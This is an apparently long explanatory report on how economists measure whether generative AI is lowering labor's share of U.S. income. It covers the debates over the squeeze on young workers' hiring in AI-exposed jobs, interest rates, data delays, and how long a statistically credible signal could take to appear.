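Splitting the labor share by AI exposure is harder, because exposure is measured by occupation and output by industry. Nobody records how much value added a company's accountants produce. Researchers therefore split worker outcomes such as wages and hours instead. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, grouped U.S. workers by AI exposure and found that AI's positive effects on wage growth and hours weakened markedly after large language models arrived. Wages and hours make up the labor share's numerator, so this is what early displacement would look like. It would mean a fall in the labor share only if output held up, which the worker data don't measure.

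*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) splits changes in the AI exposure of job postings into shifts between kinds of jobs and changes within them. The average exposure of posted jobs fell in 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers shifting their hiring toward less exposed jobs, and 39% came from changes in what employers asked for within the same kind of job. A split by industry alone would miss both changes if they happened inside each industry. These results cover only the jobs employers advertise, and a company can change its advertisements long before its total payroll changes.

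### Did the fall start too early to be AI?

Economists who have studied the decline in labor's share since 2022 disagree about its cause. One group sees it as part of a long structural decline that began before generative AI. PIMCO, a large bond-fund manager, calls the decline structural rather than cyclical. Its main evidence is that labor's share has not rebounded in expansions since the late 1990s, even during the labor shortage after the pandemic, when there were two job openings for every unemployed person. PIMCO lists weaker unions, imports from China, technology, dominant companies and accounting changes as likely causes.

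The timing supports this view. Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis's finding that the U.S. labor share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression by 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom, and credited them to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending.

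Whether the recent fall in the labor share continues an earlier trend depends on where the trend starts. In the 2017 version of the BLS data, the share fell from 62.5% in the second quarter of 2000 to 58.4% in the third quarter of 2016, or about a quarter of a point a year. At that pace, it would have fallen 1.6 points from the end of 2019 to early 2026, the same drop from its pre-pandemic level that the New York Fed economists found. But if the trend starts at the end of 2011, when the share was 56.0%, it slopes upward, and the entire fall since the pandemic is a departure from it.

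The past year's steep drop doesn't require a new cause either. If prices had risen 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as they did in 2025, with the same growth in pay and productivity, the share would have ended the year where it started. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of inflation, because over a full year some employers give bigger raises when prices jump.

PIMCO's argument from the labor shortage has two weaknesses. The labor share's failure to rebound could be partly cyclical, because inflation surged in 2021 and 2022. AI could also be one of the current causes of a structural decline that began before it, since PIMCO lists technology among the causes and expects AI to push the share down further.

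### Is there any fall since ChatGPT?

Joel Prakken argues more directly in Haver Analytics that if his tax-adjusted labor share has not fallen since ChatGPT's release, there is no decline to attribute to AI.

On timing, Prakken's comparison is the strongest evidence against an AI effect through the first quarter of 2026, but the economy's position in the cycle makes it less conclusive. The comparison begins at the end of 2022, after two years of high inflation had squeezed labor's share. If the older cyclical pattern still held, the share should have risen in the following years as pay caught up, so a flat share could combine a normal recovery with a downward push from something else, possibly AI. If the pattern since 2000 is the right guide, no recovery was due, and a flat share means that nothing new happened. Which pattern applies depends again on β, or on whatever else one uses to predict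 the recovery.

The industry pattern doesn't settle the question, because effects in a few industries can be too small to see in the overall labor share. If industries exposed to AI earn a third of all income, a one-point fall in their labor share would lower the overall share by only about a third of a point. Tariffs, bonuses or a data revision could easily mask a change that small.

Other economists quoted in the press are more willing to credit AI. In Scheid's article, Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union points to spending on data centers, whose returns go mostly to shareholders. James Knightley of the bank ING says AI has raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring. Neither offers a way to separate AI's effect from the unwinding of the hiring rush, the explanation better supported by Philip Luck's comparison of industries.

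### Will AI deepen the fall?

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech on November 12, 2026, that measurement explains part of the decline in the labor share but that a downward trend remains, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He said the trend began in 2001, sped up after the pandemic, and became particularly steep in the past year. He did not claim that AI caused the decline. But Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that he said the share will keep sliding if a few companies come to dominate AI, the scenario he had described in July.

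The past year's fall looks steep partly because it is based on old data. Barr cited the 52.8% figure for the second quarter of 2026, published before the September update removed nearly half of that fall.

Unlike a forecast such as Barr's, a related argument by the economist Paul Krugman can be partly tested on the years from 2022 to 2026. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Krugman argues that AI is drawing investment away from housing, factories and offices. Data centers employ very few people for the capital they use, so demand for labor falls and wages grow more slowly, even if AI replaces nobody.

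Under Krugman's mechanism, slower wage growth would spread to every industry that hires from the same pool of workers, so the labor share would fall broadly and within industries, as the New York Fed economists found. A broad fall is therefore good evidence against displacement but not against Krugman's mechanism. The timing fits less well, since the post-pandemic decline began before AI investment was large enough to crowd out much else, though crowding out could have contributed in 2025 and 2026. One test would be whether wages grew most slowly in the industries or regions that lost the most investment.

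### One country, one episode

AI's effect is hard to separate because the aggregate labor share gives only one number per quarter, and at least five things have affected it since 2022: the long decline, the unwinding of surplus staff, tariffs, the price jump and possibly AI. Many different combinations of the five fit the observed fall equally well.

Normally a comparison group would help. Economists often estimate a policy's effect by building a "synthetic" version of the affected country from a weighted mix of countries that didn't adopt it. When the series have strong trends, such a mix can fit well by accident. *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) deals with this by first separating trend from cycle, and recommends Hamilton's regression for this because it uses only past data. It then extends the affected country's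 own trend from the data before the event.

This approach has two problems when applied to AI. The result depends on the extrapolated trend, and for the labor share, trends starting in 2000 and 2011 point in opposite directions. AI has also reached every country, so comparing countries can't measure an effect common to all of them. If the U.S. share fell by 1.5 points and the mix of other countries by 1 point, the half-point gap would reflect how much more AI affected the United States, along with American tariffs and any other differences.

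Comparing industries or occupations gives many more observations, but it misses any effect of AI that they share. Suppose the labor share falls by two points in industries that use AI heavily and by one point elsewhere. The comparison attributes the one-point difference to AI. But if displaced workers moved to the other industries and held down pay there, AI also caused part of the fall in those industries, and its total effect is larger than one point. If cheaper AI services raised the demand for workers elsewhere, the total effect is smaller than that. Economists call this the missing intercept. A comparison can show how much more one group lost than another, but estimating the effect on the whole economy requires a model.

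## Which job-market data could show AI displacement first?

A comparison that misses AI's effect on the whole economy can still give an early warning of displacement. If companies stop hiring for certain jobs because AI does the work, data on those jobs should show it long before the labor share moves. The most closely watched evidence is that employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen well behind in jobs exposed to AI. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason, partly because young workers in the same kinds of jobs also fell behind after the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

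### How an exposure comparison works

Researchers first rank occupations by AI exposure. Most use scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. In these scores, a task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need additional software to do so. Another measure, from the AI company Anthropic, tracks how often people use its model Claude for each occupation's tasks.

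The researchers then compare how employment changed in more and less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release. If employment grew 8% in the less exposed jobs and fell 10% in the more exposed ones, employment in the more exposed jobs is about 17% lower than if it had kept pace (0.90 / 1.08 ≈ 0.83).

The gap measures AI's effect only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before 2022. They can also run placebo tests, which repeat the calculation for a period when generative AI can't have mattered. A similar gap between 2015 and 2019 would mean that exposed jobs differ from other jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

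Some studies also use older workers as a comparison group. They calculate the gap separately for young and older workers and subtract one from the other, which gives a triple difference:

change in [log(young exposed / young other) − log(older exposed / older other)]

If older workers' employment grew 4% in exposed jobs and 8% elsewhere, their gap is about 4%. The triple difference is then −0.14, so young workers in exposed jobs fell about 13% further behind their peers elsewhere than older workers did. The subtraction removes the effect of a software slump that hurts programmers of all ages equally, but not that of a hiring freeze, which mainly hurts people who don't have a job yet.

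### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed records from the payroll provider ADP. Their August 2026 revision follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

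The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Quits and layoffs can't explain it, because both became rarer for young people in highly exposed jobs, and the drop was no smaller than for those in jobs with little exposure.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 10% more where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. Working alongside Claude was not associated with such a decline, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. An ordinary slump wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

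The 19% gap is large for the people affected, but its effect on the labor share is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 were less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so this group was under 6% of employees. The 21-point difference in growth amounts to at most 1.2% of all jobs. If those workers would have earned half the average pay, none of them found other work and output didn't change, total compensation would be 0.6% lower. That would lower a labor share of 53% by about 0.3 point over three and a half years.

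One of the finding's three main weaknesses is that education may explain part of it. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment growth was 18 points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Controlling for the percentage of workers in each occupation with a college degree reduced the gap to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same control reduced it from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the pandemic damaged graduates' schooling, the smaller gaps are better estimates of AI's effect. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, the control removes part of that effect.

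The groups also moved apart before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. The end of a pandemic boom therefore explains that loss but not the further fall of 17 or 18 points since.

The third weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference,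 but it would be unwise to apply the 19% to the whole country.

Pay has diverged much less than employment. But the ADP figures cover only base pay, and bonuses and stock matter most in highly exposed, well-paid jobs. If employers were cutting bonuses for exposed workers, these data would not show it.

### Government records and company adoption

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar decline in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from administrative records linking employers and employees. These data identify industries but not occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as banking in Ohio, by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the decline came from fewer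 hires.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but mainly because the number of young employees had shrunk. An employer that goes from hiring 20 people a year with a staff of 100 to hiring 16 with a staff of 80 has the same hiring rate but four fewer openings a year.

Tucker also estimated that monetary policy caused up to a quarter of the decline, which would leave at least 9 of the 12.4 points to other causes. AI is only one of those causes, because some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

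*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) takes a different approach, comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't. It uses LinkedIn résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 U.S. firms and counts firms as adopters if they had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It then fell by about 9% relative to those firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing.

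This design also allows a comparison of juniors with seniors in the same company and quarter, which removes the effects of anything that affects the whole company, such as a loss of customers. The fall was again about 9%. As in the ADP data, it came from slower hiring. Junior workers at adopting firms left their jobs less often than those at other firms.

The decline started in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, which is suspiciously early because few companies could have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, and note that the decline could prove temporary if those employers overestimated AI. They can't test this explanation with their data. They tested whether changes in interest rates affect junior workers at adopting firms differently, and found no evidence that they do.

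Job postings point to an even earlier start. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the gap opened in 2021–22, and its trend didn't change at the release. It disappeared once they accounted for how suitable each job was for remote work, possibly because companies are less willing to train beginners who aren't in the office. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work cut the gap only from 18 points to 15. The studies use different data and different definitions of a junior worker, so it isn't clear which is right.

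### Null results, Denmark and France

Studies that compare workers of all ages have mostly found no sign of AI displacement. The best known come from the Budget Lab at Yale, Bharat Chandar (a co-author of the ADP study), and the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (2025) describes the Budget Lab's finding, made with Brookings, that AI's impact on U.S. jobs had so far been small.

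Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated the three comparisons with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate:

| Comparison | Period | Change in exposed jobs relative to others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Employment +1% | −5% to +8% |
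| Chandar | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Employment +1% | −5% to +6% |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | November 2022 to January 2026 | Unemployment rate +0.2 point | −0.15 to +0.6 point |

The rise in relative unemployment is no larger than the 0.3-point rise that the same method gives for 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

These results are compatible with the ADP study, which also found little change for all ages combined. Young workers are too small a group for their losses to show up in an all-age average, and the ranges are wide enough to allow for substantial displacement. TechInformed reports that Massenkoff and McCrory also found tentative signs that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations had slowed.

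Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could observe which workplaces encouraged employees to use AI. As Meng and Chen describe, young Danes have also lost ground in exposed jobs, but not especially at those workplaces. If AI were replacing beginners, the losses should be concentrated where employers promote it. The test isn't perfect, because employees also use AI without encouragement, and a company may hire less because a competitor with AI is taking its customers. But it suggests that exposed jobs share some other problem. In a study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, adoption was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers, which conflicts more directly with Hosseini and Lichtinger's result.

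In France, permanent hiring and terminations have both fallen among young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. This resembles the American pattern, in which people who already have jobs keep them while newcomers struggle to get hired. Swedish researchers note that rules protecting long-serving employees can produce the same age gap without any new technology, because an employer that needs to shrink for any reason has to cut its newest staff first.

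### Young workers fell behind after earlier recessions too

If AI caused the gap between young and older workers, a similar gap shouldn't have appeared before AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found one around both the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. They used Quarterly Workforce Indicators from 21 states and classified industries in those earlier years by today's AI exposure.

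| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about 15%, 18% and 16%. Generative AI was not available in 2001 or 2008, so something else can cause a gap this large.

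A general slowdown in hiring could reduce young workers' employment more in AI-exposed jobs than in other jobs, even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, whereas many people start warehouse work at 18. If a bank has 100 analysts aged 22 to 25, evenly spread by age, it needs to hire 25 graduates a year to replace those who turn 26. If every employer then cuts hiring by a fifth, the bank hires 20 a year and has 90 young analysts after two years. A warehouse whose 22- to 25-year-olds all joined at 18 still has as many of them as before, because the workers it didn't hire would still be teenagers. Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs would therefore show a 10% gap that AI did not cause.

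Hiring has been weak. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calls the low hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. It also says that high-tech industries employ only about a tenth of college-educated workers and haven't had large job losses from AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this explanation fits only partly. They see a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where people enter exposed and unexposed jobs at more similar ages.

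In both earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment seems to have grown slightly, although the estimate is imprecise. The United States also wasn't in a recession between 2022 and 2025. Meng and Chen calculated the triple difference for 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–09 recession. Nearly all fell between −0.08 and +0.08, so the recent −0.178 is about twice as large as an expansion would normally produce.

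They also tested whether AI exposure is what sets the affected industries apart by reassigning the "exposed" label at random 999 times. When any industry could get the label, a gap as large as the real one almost never appeared. When they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, so that one kind of financial company could swap with another, about 12% of the random assignments produced a gap at least as large. This makes it hard to separate AI exposure from whatever else was happening in the sectors where exposed industries cluster.

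The historical evidence doesn't rule out AI, since different causes can produce the same gap, but it does make the gap alone weak evidence of displacement. A gap that keeps growing after hiring recovers, or one that follows AI use from company to company, would be stronger evidence. The American résumé data and the Danish workplace data conflict on whether the gap follows AI use.

### Interest rates and timing

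Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation of the ADP results flawed. Job postings began falling about six months before ChatGPT came out, a decline they link to rising interest rates. Harvard economist David Deming makes the same point about junior hiring in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), and concludes that something other than AI started the decline.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to both parts of this argument. On interest rates, they used existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, since the most sensitive jobs are in fields like construction, where AI does little. Relative employment also fell for the most exposed young workers, both in occupations that are sensitive to interest rates and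 in those that aren't. In the August revision, controlling for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged.

The reply depends on an accurate measure of interest-rate sensitivity. The estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. The 2022 rate increases may have hurt software companies unusually badly because they depended on cheap funding, and an average based on earlier decades could miss that. However, excluding technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the ADP results, so a slump limited to technology can't be the whole explanation.

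Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly agree with their critics about timing. When they remove changes that affected a company's whole workforce, the decline for exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. By this measure, the gap grew from 13% in July 2025 to about 16% in October.

A start in 2024 is easier to reconcile with AI than a start in early 2023, because companies had had more time to use the technology. It also weakens the objection about postings, since a decline in 2022 is weak evidence about the cause of one that began two years later. But if 2024 is right, the immediate drops found by Tucker and by Hosseini and Lichtinger probably had other causes, or came from employers acting on expectations.

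The start appears later still in the household survey. Meng and Chen found that young workers in exposed occupations had fallen behind by only about 2% on average between November 2022 and June 2025, well within the noise. From July 2025 to September 2026, the gap averaged 12%. But this result is fragile. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight instead of adding up national employment, the gap shrank to 2% and could have been zero.

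If higher interest rates were the only cause, the gap should have stopped growing some time after rates peaked in 2023, but it was still widening in June 2026. This counts against the interest-rate explanation but not against a general shortage of openings, which has outlasted the rate increases.

### How the indicators compare

An ideal early indicator would arrive quickly, include all pay, have a natural comparison group and ignore the business cycle. None does all four.

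| Indicator | Delay | Includes bonuses? | Comparison group | Sensitivity to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Days to weeks for online postings | No pay data | Less exposed jobs; senior openings | Very high |
| Hires and separations by age | About six weeks in ADP data; eight months or more in Census data | No pay data | Older workers in the same jobs | High |
| Employment by exposure | Weeks in the household survey; about six weeks in ADP data | No pay data | Less exposed jobs; older workers | Moderate for all ages, high for the young |
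| Unemployment by occupation | Weeks | No pay data | Less exposed occupations | High |
| Relative wages | About six weeks for base pay; five months or more for total pay | Only in unemployment-insurance records | Less exposed jobs; new hires compared with existing staff | Moderate |
| Unit labor costs by industry | About five weeks for manufacturing; up to a year or more for most others | Yes | Industries that use little AI | High |
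| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | Days to weeks | No pay data | None | High |

Vacancies should move first, but they also fall in an ordinary slump, so they are the least useful for identifying the cause. AI can also distort the count by making job advertisements easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that it led employers to post more jobs they were less intent on filling. Vacancies could therefore hold steady while hiring falls.

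Data on hires by age measure displacement more directly, because the losses so far have appeared in hiring. The Census Bureau's figures arrive late, and its release for the third quarter of 2026 runs only to the end of 2025. ADP's records are much faster, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) is part of a monthly series that tracks them by age and AI exposure. However, the sample is weighted toward large firms and exposed occupations. A reader can use ADP for the first sign and wait for the Census data to confirm it.

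Unemployment rates by occupation miss the people most affected by displacement so far. The household survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so the rate for programmers leaves out a graduate who is looking for programming work but has never had a job. If she takes a job in a café, she no longer counts as unemployed.

Relative wages respond slowly, and changes in staffing distort them. To avoid this distortion, the ADP study followed people who stayed with the same employer, and found that their real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. The slower growth was not limited to young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship to exposure. Tucker, whose records include more types of pay, found slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries.

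Unit labor costs by industry are the only indicator in the table that can be converted directly into the labor share, by dividing them by the industry's output price. They also account for output, unlike the job counts. Suppose an insurance company's output stays at $100 million while its payroll falls from $60 million to $57 million because it has stopped replacing clerks. With steady prices, its unit labor cost falls by 5%. If its output had also fallen by 5%, its unit labor cost wouldn't have changed, and the drop in clerks would reflect weak business.

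Unit labor costs also fall when companies work off surplus staff, and for most industries the figures arrive too late to give a first warning of displacement, so they are better for checking an earlier one. If hiring of young workers falls in jobs exposed to AI, and a year later unit labor costs have fallen most in the industries that use AI heavily while their output has kept growing, displacement becomes a much stronger explanation than either piece of evidence would make it alone.

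### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Announcements that a company is cutting jobs because of AI get the most attention but are the weakest evidence in the table. A company doesn't know how many people it would employ without AI. If it adopts AI in the same year that it loses a major customer, its managers can't easily work out which of the two made a given job unnecessary.

Managers also have reasons to choose one explanation for layoffs over another. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it overhired or has disappointing sales. Other companies avoid mentioning AI because they fear a backlash from staff and customers. These pressures change with public opinion, so a rise in layoffs attributed to AI may partly reflect a change in what companies are willing to say.

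The count of layoffs that companies blame on AI is also small compared with ordinary job losses. At a layoff rate of 1% of payrolls, about 1.6 million Americans are laid off in a normal month. If companies blamed AI for 20,000 of those layoffs, that would be about one in 80. The count also leaves out anyone the same companies hired for other work.

Layoff counts will miss AI displacement if employers adjust by not hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. Yet in their own data, which run into 2025, junior workers at companies that adopted AI became less likely to leave or lose their jobs than those elsewhere. Hiring fell instead, so anyone who counted dismissals because managers expected them would have missed the change.

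Unemployment-insurance claims are a better source on layoffs because they come from workers and don't depend on the employer's explanation. Researchers can match claimants' former jobs to AI exposure and compare them with everyone else's jobs. A 2026 study of California claims did this and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. National payroll data show no such rise among young workers, so any increase in layoffs may be limited to more experienced workers or to California, which has an unusually large technology industry.

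## How soon could a credible signal appear?

If AI use grows very fast and employers turn all the time it saves into job cuts, a credible signal could appear in the labor share around March 2028. If AI use keeps growing at its recent pace, the signal would not appear until about 2030, or the mid-2030s if employers turn only half of that time into job cuts. These dates depend on how long agencies take to publish reliable figures, how fast AI's effect grows, and how large the effect must be to stand out from the labor share's ordinary swings.

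### When the figures arrive

The second quarter of 2026 ended on June 30. Its labor share has changed with almost every release since:

| Date | What agencies published | Labor share, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2026 | BLS's preliminary estimate | 52.9% |
| September 3, 2026 | BLS's revised estimate | 52.8% |
| September 30, 2026 | BEA's annual update, which entered the BLS figures on November 5 | about 53.4% |
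| Late November 2026 | BEA's first estimate using the wage census | due from BLS on December 8 |
| Around September 2027 | BEA's next annual update | not yet known |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis receives the wage census about four and a half months after a quarter ends, so a reading of labor's share that includes bonuses takes more than five months. The 2026 annual update came out before the second-quarter census arrived, so the second-quarter reading will stay provisional until the next annual update, about 15 months after the quarter ended.

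Delays can be longer. A 43-day government shutdown held up the productivity release for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute (2026), and the household survey has no data for October 2025. Old figures can also change. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters, which raised productivity growth. The revision hardly affects the labor share, because hours cancel out of it except in the estimate for the self-employed, but it changes the evidence on why the share moved.

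Figures on AI use arrive much sooner. ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey* shows that the estimate of AI-assisted work hours for the second quarter of 2026 came out on June 18, before the quarter ended. Payroll records from ADP take about six weeks, while the Census Bureau's hiring data take eight months or more.

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, the BLS count of jobs by occupation, is the slowest source. In October 2026 its latest estimates were for May 2025. Each estimate also pools six survey dates spread over three years. By Meng and Chen's figures, AI assisted 4.9% of work hours in May 2025 but an average of only about 2.5% across the six dates. A sudden drop in an occupation's employment would therefore show up gradually over three years.

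### How large could the effect be by now?

The best available estimate of how much work AI saves comes from a survey of workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Among employed adults aged 18 to 64, AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in mid-2026, and the reported savings rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of hours.

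Suppose employers cut paid hours by exactly the number of hours saved, while output, prices and hourly pay stay the same. A labor share of 53% would then fall by 53 × 0.014, or about 0.7 percentage points, at the late-2024 level of savings, and by 53 × 0.022, or about 1.2 percentage points, at the mid-2026 level. These are cumulative declines since generative AI arrived.

Labor's share falls just as much without job cuts if companies produce more in the same hours and hourly pay doesn't rise to match. The share doesn't change if workers win raises equal to the productivity gain or use the saved time for longer breaks.

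The true effect could be larger than 1.2 points. If the workers who save time earn 50% more than average, their saved hours are worth 3.3% of pay instead of 2.2%, and labor's share falls by about 1.7 points. The survey also misses work that AI does without any employee using it. If a company has an AI agent handle its invoices and eliminates the clerk's job, there is no clerk left to report saving time. But the effect could also be smaller, because workers may overestimate how much time they save.

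Even the full effect of AI is small next to other recent movements in the labor share. Faster price growth lowered the share by about 0.6 point in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Reported time savings from AI rose by 0.8 percentage points over the six quarters to mid-2026, which would lower the share by about 0.4 point if employers kept all of the gain. At that pace, AI would take more than two years to lower the share by 0.6 point. It could explain about 0.3 point of the nearly one-point fall in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

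### How long does noise take to average out?

Averaging more quarters reduces noise, but slowly, because the labor share tends to stay high or low for several quarters at a time. If σ is the standard deviation of the cyclical part of the share and ρ is the correlation between one quarter and the next, then the average of n quarters has this variance:

variance = (σ² / n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ^k], summing over k from 1 to n − 1

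The formula assumes that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra quarter between observations. If ρ were zero, the bracket would equal 1, and 16 quarters would reduce the standard error (the square root of the variance) to 0.25σ. With ρ at 0.77, they would reduce it only to about 0.61σ. The 0.77 comes from the text of Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis's 2006 draft, though a table there has 0.78.

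A common standard is that a change should be at least two standard errors, so detecting a lasting fall of half a point requires a standard error of 0.25 point or less. The table shows the standard error in points for three values of σ. The first two are illustrations, and Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis measured the third, 0.47, for 1954 to 2004.

| Quarters averaged | σ = 0.30 | σ = 0.40 | σ = 0.47 |
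|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A half-point fall would take about 5 quarters to detect if σ is 0.3, 15 quarters if it is 0.4, and 23 quarters, or nearly six years, if it is 0.47. An error of 0.07 in σ can therefore change the wait by two years, and nobody knows how large the cycle will be over the next few years.

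These figures also assume that the analyst knows exactly what the share would have been without AI. In practice the analyst compares the share with an earlier average, which is noisy too. If that average covers three years, the wait at σ = 0.3 grows from 5 quarters to 14. At σ = 0.4 no number of later quarters is enough, because the three-year average alone has a standard error of 0.27 point.

An unknown trend is harder to deal with. The labor share fell by about a quarter of a point a year from 2000 to 2016. If that decline continued, the average of the next 15 quarters would be half a point below today's level even without any effect from AI. Waiting longer reduces the noise, but it also allows the trend to produce a larger decline that could be mistaken for AI's effect. The values of σ and ρ don't account for this because they describe the data after a filter removed slow movements.

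### What the null results rule out

Comparing occupations avoids some of these problems, because data on many occupations provide more information than one national percentage. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss could still be consistent with the null results for workers of all ages.

Meng and Chen start with a benchmark they call full conversion, in which employers turn every hour saved by AI into lost jobs. In the survey data, each hour of work done with AI saves about 0.36 hour, so under full conversion an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. They then estimate the largest job loss per AI hour that is still compatible with the employment data. An upper bound below 0.36 would rule out full conversion.

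In their version of the Budget Lab comparison, which runs from early 2022 to early 2026, the upper bound is 0.39, so the data can't rule out that employers have already turned all the time saved by AI into fewer jobs. In their version of Chandar's comparison, the bound is 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35.

The calculation can be roughly reconstructed from Meng and Chen's figures, which imply that the share of hours spent with AI was about 13 percentage points higher in the exposed occupations than in the comparison group. If each hour with AI saved 0.36 hour and all the saved time turned into lower employment, employment in the exposed occupations would fall about 4.6% relative to the comparison group. That is just inside the estimate's 95% range, which runs from a 5.0% loss to a 7.6% gain.

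The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a given probability, by convention 80%. It equals about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error here is about 3.2 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is a relative loss of about 9%. If the true loss were 4.6%, the test would detect a significant fall only about 30% of the time.

The comparison is valid only if employment responds to AI hours in the same way in every occupation, workers who lose exposed jobs do not push up employment in the comparison group, and the two groups were not already drifting apart for other reasons. Meng and Chen tested the last assumption by removing the 2015–2019 trend, which lowered the Budget Lab bound only to 0.38. They also match survey data on workers aged 18 to 64 with job counts that cover all ages.

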